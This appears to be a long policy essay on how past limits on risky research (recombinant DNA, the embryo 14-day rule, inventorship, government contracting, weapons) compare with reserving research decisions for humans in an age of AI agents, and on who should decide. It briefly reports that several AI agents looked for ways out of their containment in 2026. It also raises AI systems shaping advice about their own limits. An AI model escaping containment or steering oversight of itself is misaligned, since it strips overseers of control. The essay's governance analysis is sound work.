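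The scientists decided all this largely among themselves, with a few lawyers present. The organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people off the agenda, so participants discussed laboratory accidents and hardly considered what the technique was for. The narrow agenda made agreement easier, but it also makes Asilomar a poor model for deciding the goals of research.

At first the rules were voluntary. The statement could only urge scientists to follow them until governments wrote their own codes. In 1976 NIH turned the scheme into guidelines and made compliance a condition of its grants. Companies that took no NIH money could ignore the guidelines, though most said they followed them.

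At a 1977 meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, infectious disease specialists concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. Government scientists put the DNA of a mouse virus into that strain and found that the DNA in this form was far less infectious than the virus itself. As such evidence accumulated, NIH relaxed the guidelines in 1978 and several times afterwards. By the early 1980s, most experiments needed only the lowest level of containment or were exempt.

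Berg and colleagues had planned for this. They wanted the strictest protection at the beginning, called their risk ratings interim, and expected later researchers to revise them upward or downward. They also asked for annual meetings to reassess the risks, and for research on whether the bacteria could survive in the wild. Molecular biologists didn't usually do that research, so they would need help from people who studied infections and ecology.

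An encyclopedia entry, *Asilomar Conference*, traces NIH's current guidelines to the 1975 meeting but notes that people still dispute the meeting's wider lessons. One reason for the dispute is that the feared outbreaks never happened, either because the precautions worked or because most of them were unnecessary. Later experiments suggest that many were unnecessary, but nobody could have known that in 1975, and the precautions delayed most of the work by only a few years.

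### Embryo research: a limit that nobody could reach

In vitro fertilisation let researchers grow human embryos outside the body, and governments had to decide for how long. The Baker Institute's *The Warnock Report and International Human Embryo Research Policies* traces the 14-day limit to a US government report of 1979, though the limit never became American law. In Britain, the philosopher Mary Warnock chaired the inquiry that produced the Department of Health & Social Security's *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984). Parliament put the limit she recommended into the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990. Researchers must stop growing an embryo 14 days after fertilisation, or earlier if the primitive streak appears.

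The primitive streak is a band of cells that shows where the body's main axis will form. It appears at about the time an embryo loses the ability to split into identical twins, so some people regard this as the point at which the embryo becomes one individual. In Progress Educational Trust's *Should we extend the 14 day period for cultivating human embryos*, a critic calls this an odd reason for a rule as important as the 14-day limit, because an embryo in a dish will never become an individual. The critic adds that many people support the limit because they think the streak is the start of the nervous system, which actually forms later.

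The limit was a compromise between people who wanted to protect embryos from the moment of fertilisation and people who saw them as cells. It gave the embryo a special status without ruling out research. Times Higher Education's *UK Parliament Science and Technology Committee Report on Human Reproductive Technologies* (2005) reports that a parliamentary committee reviewed this gradualist approach two decades later and still considered it the most ethically sound and pragmatic solution.

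Enforcement was much stronger for embryo research than for recombinant DNA. The Biomedical Scientist's *When are we human* recounts that Warnock's committee wanted a licensing authority and wanted unauthorised use of an embryo to be a crime. Parliament created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses each research project, and the law applies to private laboratories as well as public ones.

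For most of its history, though, the 14-day limit did not hold researchers back, since no embryo survived that long in a dish. The record in 2003 was 9 days. *Using human embryos in research* reports that in 2016 Shahbazi and colleagues grew embryos almost to day 14 and ended the experiment because of the limit. The limit had held in its first real test, but their success in growing embryos that long also started a campaign to move it.

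In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories follow, took growing human embryos beyond 14 days off its list of prohibited work. It asked for public discussion first, and then for specialist review of each project in countries where the law allowed such work. The HFEA has since recommended a new limit of 28 days, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. Only Parliament can change the British limit. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025) collects evidence for a wider inquiry but draws no conclusions yet.

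Williams and Johnson argue that research after day 14 is scientifically necessary, find none of the arguments against it convincing, and propose a different objective limit. They also ask whether the law should cover embryo-like structures made from stem cells. Some of these form without fertilisation, so a rule that counts days from fertilisation doesn't fit them. Researchers could use them to study much the same biology without ever reaching day 14.

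Supporters of a new limit have to explain why 28 days would be any firmer than 14. A limit that moves as soon as researchers can reach it forbids only what nobody can do yet. The best reply is that researchers stopped at the limit, published their reasons for wanting more time, and left the decision to a legislature. A company that reached a limit on AI research would have more money at stake and might be less patient.

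### Inventors: human by law, unverified in practice

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied for US patents on two inventions and named his AI system, DABUS, as the only inventor. The Federal Circuit, which hears US patent appeals, ruled against him in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022). The Patent Act calls an inventor an "individual", and the court held that this word unambiguously means a human being, as Alston & Bird's *Patent Case Summaries August 10, 2022* (2022) explains. Sterne Kessler's *Thaler v. Vidal* adds that the court had already ruled that corporations and states cannot be inventors, and that it did not decide how the law treats inventions people make with AI's help.

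The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) has since answered that question in two ways. In February 2024 it borrowed the test that courts use to decide which members of a human team are joint inventors, and asked whether the person had contributed significantly. *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) withdrew this approach. The USPTO reasoned that an AI system isn't a person, so someone who works alone with AI has no fellow inventor to be compared with. It now treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment or a database, and applies the ordinary standard of conception, which requires the inventor to have formed a "definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention".

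The law did not change between the two documents. Rich and Borella (2025) point out that both rely on the same court decisions. They attribute the new guidance to the new administration, which wanted examiners to grant patents more readily. Crowell & Moring's *AI And Inventorship In The U.S* (2026), a late-November guide for businesses, treats the 2025 version as current.

Conception is almost the opposite of human direction, which lets people delegate the method as long as they choose the goal. Under the conception standard, the person must have had the specific solution in mind, and a goal or research plan alone is not enough. Crowell & Moring contrast an engineer who designs a device and uses AI to model its performance with someone who gives an AI tool a broad objective and adopts its answer. The engineer has a good claim to be the inventor, but the other person may not, even if they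 chose the objective carefully, approved every test and decided what to do with the product. The researchers who gave Robin the name of an eye disease directed that project, but they might struggle to show that they conceived of the drugs Robin suggested.

Dickinson Wright's *Using AI To Innovate* (2026) says the hardest cases are those in which a person and an AI system develop an idea together, because nobody knows how much human contribution is enough. Renner Otto's *Again, the USPTO Comes Out with New Guidance on AI-Assisted Inventions* criticizes the USPTO for replacing its earlier test with truisms. Both criticisms seem fair, since the new guidance offers an 1890 definition of conception but no worked example of an invention that fails it.

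The USPTO also has few ways to find out. It presumes that the people named on an application are the real inventors. According to Novak Druce Carroll's *AI-Assisted Inventions* (2026), applicants have no general duty to disclose that they used AI, although they may have to if that use affects whether the invention can be patented. An applicant whose AI system did all the inventing could sign the form and face no questions about it for years.

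The real check on inventorship comes later, when competitors challenge patents in court. Mondaq's *Federal Circuit Affirms Patent Invalidity Where Inventorship Error Cannot Be Corrected* describes an April 2026 case about railings, not AI. Fortress Iron sued a rival for infringing two patents, and the lawsuit revealed that two employees of a partner company had helped to invent the product. Fortress added one of them to the patents but couldn't find the other, and it lost both patents. A rival who could show that no human had conceived an invention would have a similar incentive to challenge its patent, and could ask for the company's records in court.

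These patent rules don't stop an AI system from inventing. Without a patent, the system's owner may still sell the product or keep the method secret. Because the rules only withhold a reward, they have the most influence in industries that depend on patents, such as pharmaceuticals, and much less in AI, where companies often prefer secrecy.

### Government work that contractors may not do

US federal agencies use contractors for work ranging from cleaning to intelligence analysis, but they must keep some work for their own employees. Under a 1998 law, a function is "inherently governmental" if it is "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees have to perform it. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy's *Policy Letter 11-01, Performance of Inherently Governmental and Critical Functions* (2011) explains how to apply this definition so that significant public decisions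 are left to officials who answer to the president and are bound by the rules for federal employees.

A function is inherently governmental, meaning an official must perform it, if it meets either of two tests. The first covers work that uses the sovereign power of the state, such as arresting someone or sentencing them to prison, however little discretion it involves. The second covers discretionary decisions that commit the government to one course of action over another, unless existing rules already limit the choice and officials can review it. A supplementary list of examples includes combat, hiring federal employees, awarding contracts and choosing who receives grants.

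Contractors may still gather information, recommend a policy, choose techniques and decide which research alternatives to explore within a contract. But they must not become so involved, or write something so close to the final product, that they have effectively made the official's decision. To prevent this, an agency needs enough trained staff to judge the work independently and reject it if necessary. The agency must also consider whether time pressure would stop staff from doing so. If it would, government employees may have to do the work themselves.

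This is the closest of the lines described here to a legal definition of rubber-stamping. Whether an approval counts depends on the conditions in which people give it, and an agency that can't meet those conditions isn't supposed to delegate.

The tests leave plenty of room for argument, because almost every decision involves some discretion and reasonable people could disagree about when a draft is too close to the final product. More than 30,350 people and organisations commented on the proposed letter. About 30,000 of them used a form letter to ask that far more work be reserved, including all security and intelligence, while about 240 used another to warn that the policy would discourage agencies from using contractors. The final letter also directs agencies to keep control of "critical functions", which they need for their missions but may partly contract out. The Lexington Institute's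 *New OMB Policy On Critical Functions Opens The Door To More Insourcing* calls that category so broad and vague as to be suspect.

Enforcement depends mostly on the agencies. The Congressional Research Service (2014) notes that even if a court found a function inherently governmental under the Constitution, the executive branch might still be able to contract it out. In 2009 President Obama warned that the line had become blurred and that contractors might be doing work reserved for officials, which led to the policy letter. Agencies had relied increasingly on contractors over the previous decade, and some no longer had enough staff to supervise them.

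Yet the rule itself has lasted. In 2025 the Trump administration rewrote the federal procurement rules to remove anything that no statute required. *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 7* (Koses, 2025) lists what one agency would drop, including a long checklist for planning purchases and the procedure for competitions between contractors and government staff. The section on inherently governmental functions stayed, in plainer wording, and the 2011 policy letter remains among the requirements.

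### Weapons: a phrase that everyone can accept

The British non-profit Article 36 began campaigning in 2013 for "meaningful human control" of weapons, in response to those that could select and attack targets by themselves. The criterion is partly moral, since campaigners think a person should be responsible for each decision to kill, and partly legal, since the laws of war require judgements about whom an attack will harm.

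Governments have never agreed on what makes human control of a weapon meaningful. Since about 1980, warships have carried guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically once the crew has switched them on. Requiring a person to approve every shot would outlaw these guns and leave the ships defenceless, because missiles arrive too quickly. But if switching a weapon on were enough, a commander could release a drone to hunt for targets over a city all day and still claim to be in control. To allow the guns but not the drone, a workable definition has to limit where, when and against what a weapon may operate.

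The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, is worded more loosely. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level may vary by weapon, and the directive does not require a person to approve each target. Senior officials must review certain weapons before development and again before use.

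Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, but their forum works by consensus, so one large military power can block a treaty. In 2019 they adopted guiding principles, including that people remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks, with Russia among the three opposed. The UN Secretary-General had asked for a binding treaty by 2026, but neither the principles nor the resolution is binding.

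The line on nuclear weapons is much clearer. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had each made a similar commitment in 2022, but China had not. The Lima statement was only a statement by two leaders. It did not define control or provide for inspections, and neither government could easily check the other's command system.

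Nobody has reported a breach, but the promise is easy to keep because presidents don't want to hand this decision to a machine. The information a president sees is a harder problem, and the Lima statement doesn't mention it. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system indicated that American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, doubted that the United States would start a war with so few missiles, and reported a false alarm. He was right, and sunlight on clouds had probably triggered the satellites. If AI systems analysed the warning, listed the options and recommended one with six minutes left, a president could make the final decision and still do little more than confirm the recommendation. In a federal agency, the contracting rules would count that as a decision already made.

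### Do bright lines last longer?

A bright line is a rule that lets people see immediately whether they have crossed it, such as a limit on the number of days. A flexible standard requires judgement about questions such as whether containment matches a risk.

| Line | Criterion | Who decided | Enforcement | Did it hold? | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Containment matches estimated risk | Scientists, then NIH | Voluntary at first, then a condition of grants | Yes, and NIH loosened it as evidence accumulated | Guidelines remain, much relaxed |
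| Embryo research | 14 days or the primitive streak | An expert committee, then Parliament | Licences and criminal law | Yes, but researchers could not reach it until about 2016 | Regulator recommends 28 days |
| Inventorship | A human conceived the invention | Courts and the USPTO | Rejection of applications; lawsuits by rivals | Yes for names on the form, unknown for the actual inventing | 2025 guidance applies |
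| Government work | Sovereign power or significant discretion | Congress and the executive | Mostly by the agencies themselves | Partly; contractors sometimes took over | Rule kept in the 2025 overhaul |
| Autonomous weapons | "Meaningful" control or "appropriate" judgement | Governments, under pressure from campaigners | National review; no binding treaty | Unclear, because no definition is agreed | Principles without a treaty |
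| Nuclear weapons | People decide on use | US and Chinese presidents | None | No known breach | Political commitment only |

The cases in the table modestly favor bright lines. The 14-day limit has been law for 36 years, and checking it only requires counting days. The rule that an inventor must be human has also stayed the same, while the USPTO took less than two years to change its view of how much a human must contribute. Government contracting rules combine a vague definition with a list of clear examples. An official may not know whether a contractor who drafts a regulation is too close to deciding it, but knows that a contractor can't award a grant.

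A clear rule can last because it is easy to avoid. Researchers can study embryo models instead of embryos, and a company can name an employee as the inventor of something an AI system invented. Neither has to break a rule, so the rules seem more effective than they are. A law requiring a human signature on every AI research plan would probably last for decades for the same reason.

Flexible standards have also lasted, because their requirements can change. If the biologists at Asilomar had made their four levels permanent, laboratories would have ignored them or lobbied to abolish them by 1985. The weakness of a flexible standard is that the people who interpret it may want to loosen it. For example, agencies that wanted to save money or avoid hiring decided for themselves how much discretion a contractor could have.

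Six examples are too few to prove any of this, and they are all well known partly because they lasted. Many lines don't last, such as American policy on gain-of-function research, which officials have redrawn repeatedly since 2014. The evidence still suggests using clear rules for the few actions that could do the most damage, such as changing an AI system's safety tests without approval, and judgement for the rest.

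### What made it possible to revise them

NIH could relax its rules on recombinant DNA because the disagreement was mostly about facts. Scientists could feed modified bacteria to mice and see what happened, and they had a reason to run the tests, since good results would free them from the restrictions. Tests like these can't settle the time limit on embryo research, because no experiment shows on which day an embryo begins to matter morally. Supporters of a longer limit have had to try to persuade the public and Parliament, and have been trying for a decade.

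Rules about AI research would need both kinds of revision. Testing can show whether an agent plans chemistry experiments as safely as people do, but not whether people should choose which diseases to study. If one rule covered both decisions, good test results might lead a regulator to relax human control over the choice of diseases as well, which the tests can't settle.

Evidence about AI also goes out of date, which the evidence about bacteria did not. The laboratory strain of *E. coli* that specialists judged safe in 1977 was much the same organism five years later, so each experiment added to what they knew. An AI company may replace its model within months, and the new one can behave differently. Regulators would have to repeat at least some of the tests for each new model, or accept only evidence about things that stay the same, such as equipment that physically can't handle a dangerous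 pathogen. The weakened bacteria were a protection of this kind. But bacteria can't look for a way out of their container, whereas several AI agents did so in 2026.

Who can revise a line also matters. The USPTO could replace its guidance overnight, which made it easy to correct but also let a new administration change it without any new evidence. Parliament is slower and harder to lobby in private. It is better for a rule to change slowly when a breach would be irreversible, as long as someone can tighten it quickly in an emergency. Every revision to the rules on recombinant DNA and embryo research has loosened them or proposed to. None of these cases shows that a society can tighten a line once an industry has grown up on the other side of it.

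### From contractors to AI agents

The containment rules for recombinant DNA and the 14-day limit on embryo research would still apply if an AI agent ran the laboratory, but neither would require a person to choose the agent's goals. These limits are better models for restricting dangerous experiments than for keeping people in charge of research. Asilomar also concerned a few hundred specialists, most of whom worked in public institutions and knew one another, and they could postpone an experiment without losing a market.

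The contracting rules transfer best because they cover work that someone else could do, perhaps better or more cheaply, and set out what officials must still do themselves. For example, an AI agent could summarise 400 research proposals, check their budgets and rank them for an official who has to choose 20. By the policy letter's logic, this is legitimate help if the official has time to read the serious contenders and can defend a different choice, but not if the ranking arrives the evening before the awards and the official has never disagreed with one.

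The policy letter also directs agencies to give their own employees enough of the work to build skills and preserve knowledge, even where contractors could do it. A university that applied this to research would keep some projects for people so that it still had staff who could judge an agent's results.

The comparison has limits. An agency can sue a contractor, and the contractor's employees can go to prison. A contractor also works at roughly the same speed as the officials who supervise it, whereas an agency that used AI agents would have to limit their work to what its officials could judge independently.

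American law may already require people to choose who receives federal research grants. That choice is on the list of inherently governmental functions, so an agency can't leave it to a contractor. It is less clear whether an agency could leave it to its own AI system. The definition requires federal employees to perform such functions, and software isn't an employee. But the policy letter containing that definition deals with contractors, and an agency might argue, as the USPTO does about inventions, that AI is only a tool its employees use. That argument would be stronger if an employee made the choice than if an employee only submitted the AI's list of recipients.

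## Who should decide, and by what procedure?

A rule that reserves a field for human direction could come from AI companies, expert commissions, legislatures and their regulators, international bodies or citizens' assemblies. A citizens' assembly is a group of people, picked by lottery to resemble the population, who study a question and recommend an answer. All five have taken part in decisions about AI or other risky research, and they fail in different ways.

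### AI companies

AI companies know the most about their own models and can act fastest. Anthropic needed nobody's permission to adopt its 14-day waiting period. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also promised independent evaluators the kind of access to their systems that employees have. But their managers answer to boards and investors and can rewrite a voluntary policy when it becomes inconvenient.

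Even managers who want to slow down may be unable to do it alone. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, compare the race between companies to a stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays in position, but any of them can leave to catch a hare. All would rather share the stag, and they leave only if they doubt that the others will stay. For AI companies, the stag is progress slow enough for people to make it safe, and the hare is a temporary lead.

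Companies find it harder to trust one another as their number grows. Suppose a share of the stag is worth 10, a hare is worth 4, and a hunter who stays gets nothing if any companion leaves. Staying is worthwhile only if the chance that everyone else stays is above 40 percent. With one companion, that person must be more than 40 percent likely to stay, but with four who decide independently, each must be about 80 percent likely to stay.

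Landemore and Tang think companies need a way to verify that their rivals are keeping to the agreed pace, and a witness everyone believes. The evaluators could do some of this verification. But the companies engage them and set the risk thresholds they apply, so rival companies have little reason to trust their verdicts, and rival governments have even less.

Companies might also use safety rules to shut out competitors. The National's *'Pro-human' or 'sick conspiracy'?* (2026) quotes Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the US Federal Trade Commission, who recalled that AT&T sought regulation in 1913 and got a 70-year monopoly. Mark MacCarthy of Georgetown University, who has studied antitrust policy for decades, said the comparison was not quite accurate. He wants mandatory safety testing and liability for harm, but he thinks vague agreements to slow down could backfire, because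 he blames the recent incidents on careless design and testing, not on more capable AI.

Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas propose that a citizens' assembly with members from all over the world join or replace OpenAI's appointed board members, according to Democracy Without Borders. The assembly would still depend on managers for information about the models.

### Expert commissions

The US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity whether journals should publish the details of the two disputed bird flu projects of 2011. The board first advised against publishing the full methods. In March 2012, after the researchers had revised their papers, it recommended publishing both, one unanimously and the other by 12 votes to 6.

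An expert commission can judge evidence that other decision-makers would struggle to follow, and it answers to whoever appoints it. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than the federal government or industry to handle AI guardrails. Expertise helps less when people disagree about values. Experts also tend to come from the field under review, so they may share its assumptions or depend on its grants.

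### Legislatures and regulators

Voters can remove legislators, whose laws can bind private companies as well as public laboratories. The British Parliament wrote the Warnock committee's 14-day limit into law. Congress has done much less about AI. *'Clear safety rules' needed amid rapid AI advances, says Bernie Sanders* (The National, 2026) reports that Senator Sanders complained in September that it had passed no meaningful legislation. He said his planned bill would pause development until there were safety rules "developed by the most knowledgeable scientists in the country". Under this plan, legislators would decide that there should be a line but leave scientists to decide where to put it.

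Legislatures are slow, and companies lobby them. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, alleged at the same event that AI executives had tried to slip liability protection into several bills. Rose also says the government lacks AI expertise, which can leave legislators dependent on the companies they want to regulate. A regulator can hire specialists and act faster, but a new president can order it to replace its rules, as happened with the 2024 pathogen policy.

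### International bodies

Mirror bacteria could harm people in countries that had no part in creating them, and only a treaty could bind every country involved. International bodies get most of their information from governments and scientific advisers, and they answer to governments. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva in July 2026, but it is a discussion forum with no binding power. Treaty negotiations often require consensus, and that requirement has delayed an agreement on autonomous weapons for years.

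Landemore and Tang see another stag hunt between the American and Chinese governments, each of which fears that slowing down would give the other the advantage. American companies cite this danger when they oppose binding rules at home, so an agreement between the two governments would also weaken the companies' main argument.

Some campaigners want the public to take part in these talks. Citizens' Track on AI hopes to attach community assemblies and global public deliberation to the UN dialogue. Patel and Wilson (2025) wrote in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* that organisers were already setting up a global assembly, though its first topic would be climate change.

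### Citizens' assemblies

Members of a citizens' assembly don't have to win an election or please investors. Most start with little technical knowledge, so organisers brief them before they deliberate. *Habermolt* (2026), a paper on using AI in deliberation, notes that people often regard an assembly's recommendations as more legitimate than those of an ordinary legislature. But voters cannot remove the members, and the organisers have a lot of influence because they write the question and choose the briefings.

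In 2025 the AI Center at EPFL, a Swiss federal university, organised a citizens' assembly on AI. According to the centre's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*, it surveyed 734 residents of French-speaking Switzerland and brought together 40 randomly selected residents. In four days, the 40 wrote 20 proposals, including a federal AI office and long-term funding for research, and meaningful human control was among their central themes. In the survey, 81 percent of respondents worried about malicious uses of AI and 59 percent about job losses. The centre interprets the survey as showing a clear demand for national governance, but only 31 percent of respondents named the Swiss government as the main actor.

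A random sample of 40 people has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, compared with about 4 for a sample of 734. The assembly's votes are therefore a poor estimate of how much of the public agrees with it. They are more useful as evidence of which arguments persuade people who have had time to study them.

The European Commission organised a larger panel, which finished in November 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* reports that about 150 randomly selected people from all 27 EU countries met for three sessions over three months. They discussed democratic resilience, with AI as one topic among many, and made 23 recommendations. The Commission said these would inform its work, which is a weak commitment. Two contributors to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* warn of a similar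 problem with online consultations, which can attract many participants without giving them real influence unless institutions commit to the process.

The wording of the question matters too. *Citizens' assembly on public services with AI* describes an assembly that began in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia in April 2026 and was asked how digital progress and AI can support a self-determined life into old age. That question lets people suggest better uses of AI, but gives them little opportunity to say that some of the work should stay with humans.

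None of these groups considered which research to let AI systems direct. They show that randomly chosen people can produce detailed proposals about AI, but not which fields, if any, such people would reserve for human direction.

### Events and polls that are not deliberation

The Pro-Human Assembly, which the Future of Life Institute held in Washington on 15 September 2026, was a day of speeches and panels in favour of regulating AI, not a citizens' assembly. The National's *Bernie Sanders and former Trump adviser to join AI event in Washington* (2026) lists Sanders, Bannon, union leaders, actors and the Archbishop of San Francisco among the people due to take part. Brumfiel (2026), in *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat*, reports that both Sanders and Bannon spoke about the possibility of AI going rogue. The event shows that people who agree on little else share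 this worry, but it didn't test what a cross-section of Americans would conclude after hearing both sides.

The Future of Life Institute polled 1,004 likely US voters in February. Its *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) reports that respondents chose between pairs of opposing statements, and that more than eight in ten backed human oversight of AI. The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) reports that voters preferred human control to faster development by 8 to 1.

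These majorities are large, but a campaigning organisation commissioned the poll, and few people would say that humanity should lose control of AI. Someone who prefers control to speed in general might change their mind if control meant waiting two more years for a vaccine, so an assembly would have to put that choice to its members.

### Three levels of authority

No single decision-maker combines technical knowledge, independence and the power to bind others, but different decision-makers can make different decisions. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities share fisheries, forests and water, distinguished three levels of rules. In a fishery run by a council, constitutional rules determine who sits on the council and how its powers can change. Collective-choice rules determine how the council sets a catch limit, and operational rules determine who may fish where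 this week.

Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, applies Ostrom's distinction to groups of AI agents that do research together. He would have people decide the agents' purposes and which risks are acceptable, and make those people accountable to everyone affected. Within these limits, agents could work without asking for permission at every step. A public funder might set the goal of a cheaper malaria vaccine, let agents try competing approaches, and reward independently confirmed progress.

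Punishing an agent achieves little because people can copy, replace or reconfigure it, so Törnberg would hold its human or corporate operator responsible. He also expects safeguards to have side effects. Agents may neglect whatever their rewards do not measure, and reviewers who gain authority through past performance may become an entrenched elite.

Törnberg's principles come from human institutions, and he stresses that nobody knows how well they will work for AI. He proposes giving similar groups of agents different rules and comparing the results. Such experiments could show whether agents keep to their goals, but not whether the goals are legitimate. Törnberg runs MoltJournal, the non-profit journal for AI agents that he uses as an example, so he has a stake in the approach.

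Heidari and Mohseni instead divide authority between affected communities and researchers, but accept that the boundary isn't sharp. For example, when a mistake could kill people, deciding how much evidence is enough involves values, even though it seems technical. Researchers and the people at risk should make that decision together.

The two schemes fit together reasonably well. The table is a synthesis that applies them to reserved domains.

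| Level | What it settles | Who is best placed to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional | Who may reserve a field, and how that power can change | A legislature, or a treaty if the harm could cross borders |
| Collective choice | Which work to reserve, how strictly and for how long | A citizens' assembly with expert advice, and a regulator that makes the rule binding |
| Operational | Whether a particular experiment may go ahead | Named scientists and laboratory committees, with outside audits |

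Companies are involved only at the operational level, as employers of the scientists, because people should not write the rules that restrict them. Companies would still have to supply evidence, since they know things about their models that nobody else does.

### A procedure in seven steps

The procedure below is also a synthesis, and nobody has tried it as a whole. Several details come from *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (2026), in which the legal scholar Kevin Frazier suggests that 100 randomly selected Americans study AI for three months and then choose three sets of principles for AI models to follow. Companies would have to adopt one of these sets to win federal contracts.

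1. Nomination. A regulator, a research funder or a scientific society asks for a decision, or members of the public do so with 100,000 signatures, the number Frazier requires for public submissions. They have to name a specific decision that an AI system might take, because a subject such as virology is too broad.
2. Evidence review. A panel of experts, some from outside the field, estimates what could go wrong, whether anyone could undo it and what slower research would cost. Members write down their estimates before they see one another's, a precaution that Törnberg recommends for reviewers.
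3. Burden of proof. A citizens' assembly decides which side has to prove its case, and how convincingly.
4. Choice of tier. The assembly recommends delegation, delegation with human oversight, human direction or prohibition. The regulator either adopts the recommendation or publishes its reasons for refusing.
5. Appeal. Laboratories, patients and people who live near a laboratory can appeal to a body that took no part in the decision. During the appeal, the restriction stays in force if the possible harm is irreversible.
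6. Expiry. The decision lasts two years, as Frazier proposes for his council's choices.
7. Scheduled review. Before the two years are over, an assembly with new members examines what happened under the rule. A technical agency can recall the assembly early if AI capabilities change.

The fourth step requires the regulator to give reasons, which is meant to keep officials from ignoring the assembly. A determined government could still ignore it, but the assembly's supporters could challenge the stated reasons in court or at an election.

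### How strong must the proof be?

In late 2025, about 68,000 people signed a Statement on Superintelligence. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) reports that they called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that this would be safe and controllable, as well as strong public support. This puts the whole burden of proof on those who want to build it, which is reasonable when nobody could undo the harm. But scientists seldom reach consensus about something nobody has built, so such a ban could last indefinitely even if most of them came to think the danger had passed.

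The opposite rule would let research continue until someone proved it harmful. That works when the risk is a bad battery, but not when it is an escaped virus, because the proof might be an epidemic.

An assembly could choose a standard between these two by comparing the possible mistakes. Let *p* be the chance that delegating the work to AI is unsafe, *D* the loss from delegating work that turns out to be unsafe, and *R* the loss from reserving work that AI could have done safely. Reserving the work is better when *p* × *D* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *R*, or in other words when

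*p* > *R* / (*R* + *D*)

| How much worse is wrongly delegating than wrongly reserving? | Reserve the work if the chance that delegation is unsafe exceeds |
|---|---|
| Equally bad | 50% |
| Twice as bad | 33% |
| 9 times as bad | 10% |
| 99 times as bad | 1% |

Experts are better placed than the assembly to estimate *p*. But how much worse one mistake is than the other depends partly on values, so the assembly should decide that, ideally before seeing the experts' estimate. Otherwise, members could choose whichever ratio gave the answer they already wanted.

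A two-year limit also needs a rule for what happens if nobody acts in time. Opponents could win by delaying the review if every restriction lapsed, but a rule might survive for decades without review if every restriction continued. Restrictions on reversible work could therefore lapse automatically, while those meant to prevent irreversible harm stayed in force until the assembly held a public vote.

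### May an AI system choose the targets of vaccine research?

Suppose a public funder nominates the choice of research targets in vaccine design. "Target" can mean the disease researchers want to prevent or the part of a virus they want the immune system to recognise. Some targets also require tests on live virus that researchers have altered. The evidence review would have to treat these separately because the possible mistakes are so different.

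| What the AI system would choose | Result of a mistake | Who has to prove their case | Plausible tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| The disease | People with a neglected disease go on waiting for a vaccine | Neither side, because tests can't settle priorities | Human direction |
| The part of the virus | A vaccine fails in animals or in trials | Those who want a restriction | Delegation |
| A target that needs tests on altered live virus | A dangerous virus might escape | Those who want to delegate | Human direction, with approval for each experiment |

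A mistake in choosing which disease to work on would be the hardest to notice, because nobody sees the vaccine that researchers never tried to make. Jimenez and colleagues warn that AI systems that evaluate grant proposals may favor proposals that resemble past work, which could leave neglected diseases further behind. People neglect those diseases too, so human direction would help only if the people setting priorities listened to patients.

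Reasonable decision-makers could disagree about whether the rules should bind private companies. A legislator might argue that a company may choose which diseases to work on however it likes, because it is spending its own money. A patient group could answer that companies rely on public research and that their choices largely determine which vaccines exist.

Who should choose which part of the virus to target is less clear than the table suggests. Heidari and Mohseni regard choosing among thousands of drug candidates as a judgement about what people care about, so they think people should make it. A regulator might reply that two parts of the same virus differ mainly in how well they work as targets, which tests can establish. Biosecurity experts might still object to delegating the choice, because the search could also produce a list of escape mutations.

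People can accept the same evidence and still disagree about what to delegate. Suppose experts see a 20 percent chance that it is unsafe to let an AI agent plan tests on live virus. An assembly member who considers wrongly delegating the work 9 times as bad as wrongly reserving it for humans would reserve it, because 20 percent is above that member's threshold of 10 percent. A member who considers it only twice as bad would delegate, because their threshold is about 33 percent. A country in the middle of an outbreak might therefore delegate the work while its neighbours reserved it.

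A charity for a rare disease could then appeal against the list of priorities, and a laboratory could appeal against the approvals for live virus. The scheduled review would be short of data. Regulators would need nearly 400 vaccine candidates chosen by AI, and as many chosen by people, to tell a 60 percent success rate in animal tests from a 50 percent one by the usual statistical standards. No country is likely to test that many in two years, so the review would have to rely on faster laboratory tests or on pooled data from several countries.

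### Should AI advise on its own limits?

AI could help an assembly with much of this work. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a proposal by De Liddo and colleagues to use AI to keep track of arguments, evidence and unresolved disagreements, while people make the judgements. The *Habermolt* team gave AI a larger role by launching a public platform where each AI agent starts from one person's views and deliberates on that person's behalf. This would let far more people take part, but if the subject were the limits on AI, AI systems would be negotiating how much freedom they should have.

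The companies that train these systems would also profit from looser limits, and a company could shape the advice without anyone outside noticing. Asking several systems helps less than it seems to. If three systems each independently missed a flaw 10 percent of the time, all three would miss it only once in a thousand cases, but if they were built on the same model, they might all miss it in nearly one case in ten. Törnberg therefore treats agreement among AI agents as weak evidence and would select reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families.

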